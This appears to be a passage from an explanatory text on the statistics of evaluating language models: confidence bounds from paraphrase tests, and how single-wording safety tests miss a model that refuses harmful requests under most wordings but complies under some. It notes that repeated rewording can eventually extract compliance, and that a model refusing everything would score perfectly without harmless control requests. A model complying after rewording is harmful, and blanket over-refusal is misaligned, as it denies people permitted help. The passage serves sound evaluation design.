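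A low rate also doesn't guarantee that every paraphrase gets the same answer. If a question has a million equally likely paraphrases, a rate of 1% allows 10,000 of them to change the answer. A model with a true rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing the test with 300 paraphrases. Someone who then tries 500 more from the same program has a 92% chance of finding at least one that changes the answer.

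Testing one paraphrase of each of 300 questions instead estimates the average rate of changed answers across questions of that kind. If no answers change, that average is below about 1%, but a few questions could still be very sensitive to wording. Setting a limit that holds for many questions at once requires a stricter calculation. If 300 paraphrases of each of 1,000 questions produce no changes, the limit for all the questions together is about 3.2% per question, with 95% confidence.

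### Safety tests with one wording per request

Suppose a safety evaluation sends a model 500 harmful requests, each in one wording, and the model refuses them all. If the requests are a random sample of a larger collection, we can be 95% confident that the model complies with fewer than about 0.6% of the requests in that collection. But for any one request, a single refusal rules out only compliance rates above 95% across its possible wordings, at the same confidence level.

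Now suppose that the model complies with 25 of the 500 requests. Two very different models could produce this result:

- Model A always complies with the same 25 requests and always refuses the other 475.
- Model B complies with every request under 5% of wordings.

The models are equally safe on average for people who ask once. If someone keeps rewording each request, model A still refuses 95% of the requests, whereas model B eventually complies with all of them. An evaluation that uses one wording per request can't distinguish the two models.

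Testing more wordings of each request can distinguish the two models. If the evaluator tries ten random wordings of each request, model A still complies with 25 requests, but model B complies at least once with about 200. With 50 wordings, model B complies at least once with about 460. The evaluator should also repeat some wordings exactly, to separate the effect of wording from chance.

Random paraphrases are a weak test of whether a model will keep refusing someone who searches for a wording that works, so an evaluation also needs wordings from people or programs that try to get around the refusal. It should also include harmless requests that differ from the harmful ones by only a word or two, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

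Some sets of changes are small enough to test in full, without sampling. For a multiple-choice question with four options, an evaluator can test all 24 orders. If the model's output contains no randomness and the answer stays the same each time, this proves that reordering the options doesn't change the answer to that question, though the proof doesn't cover any other wording.
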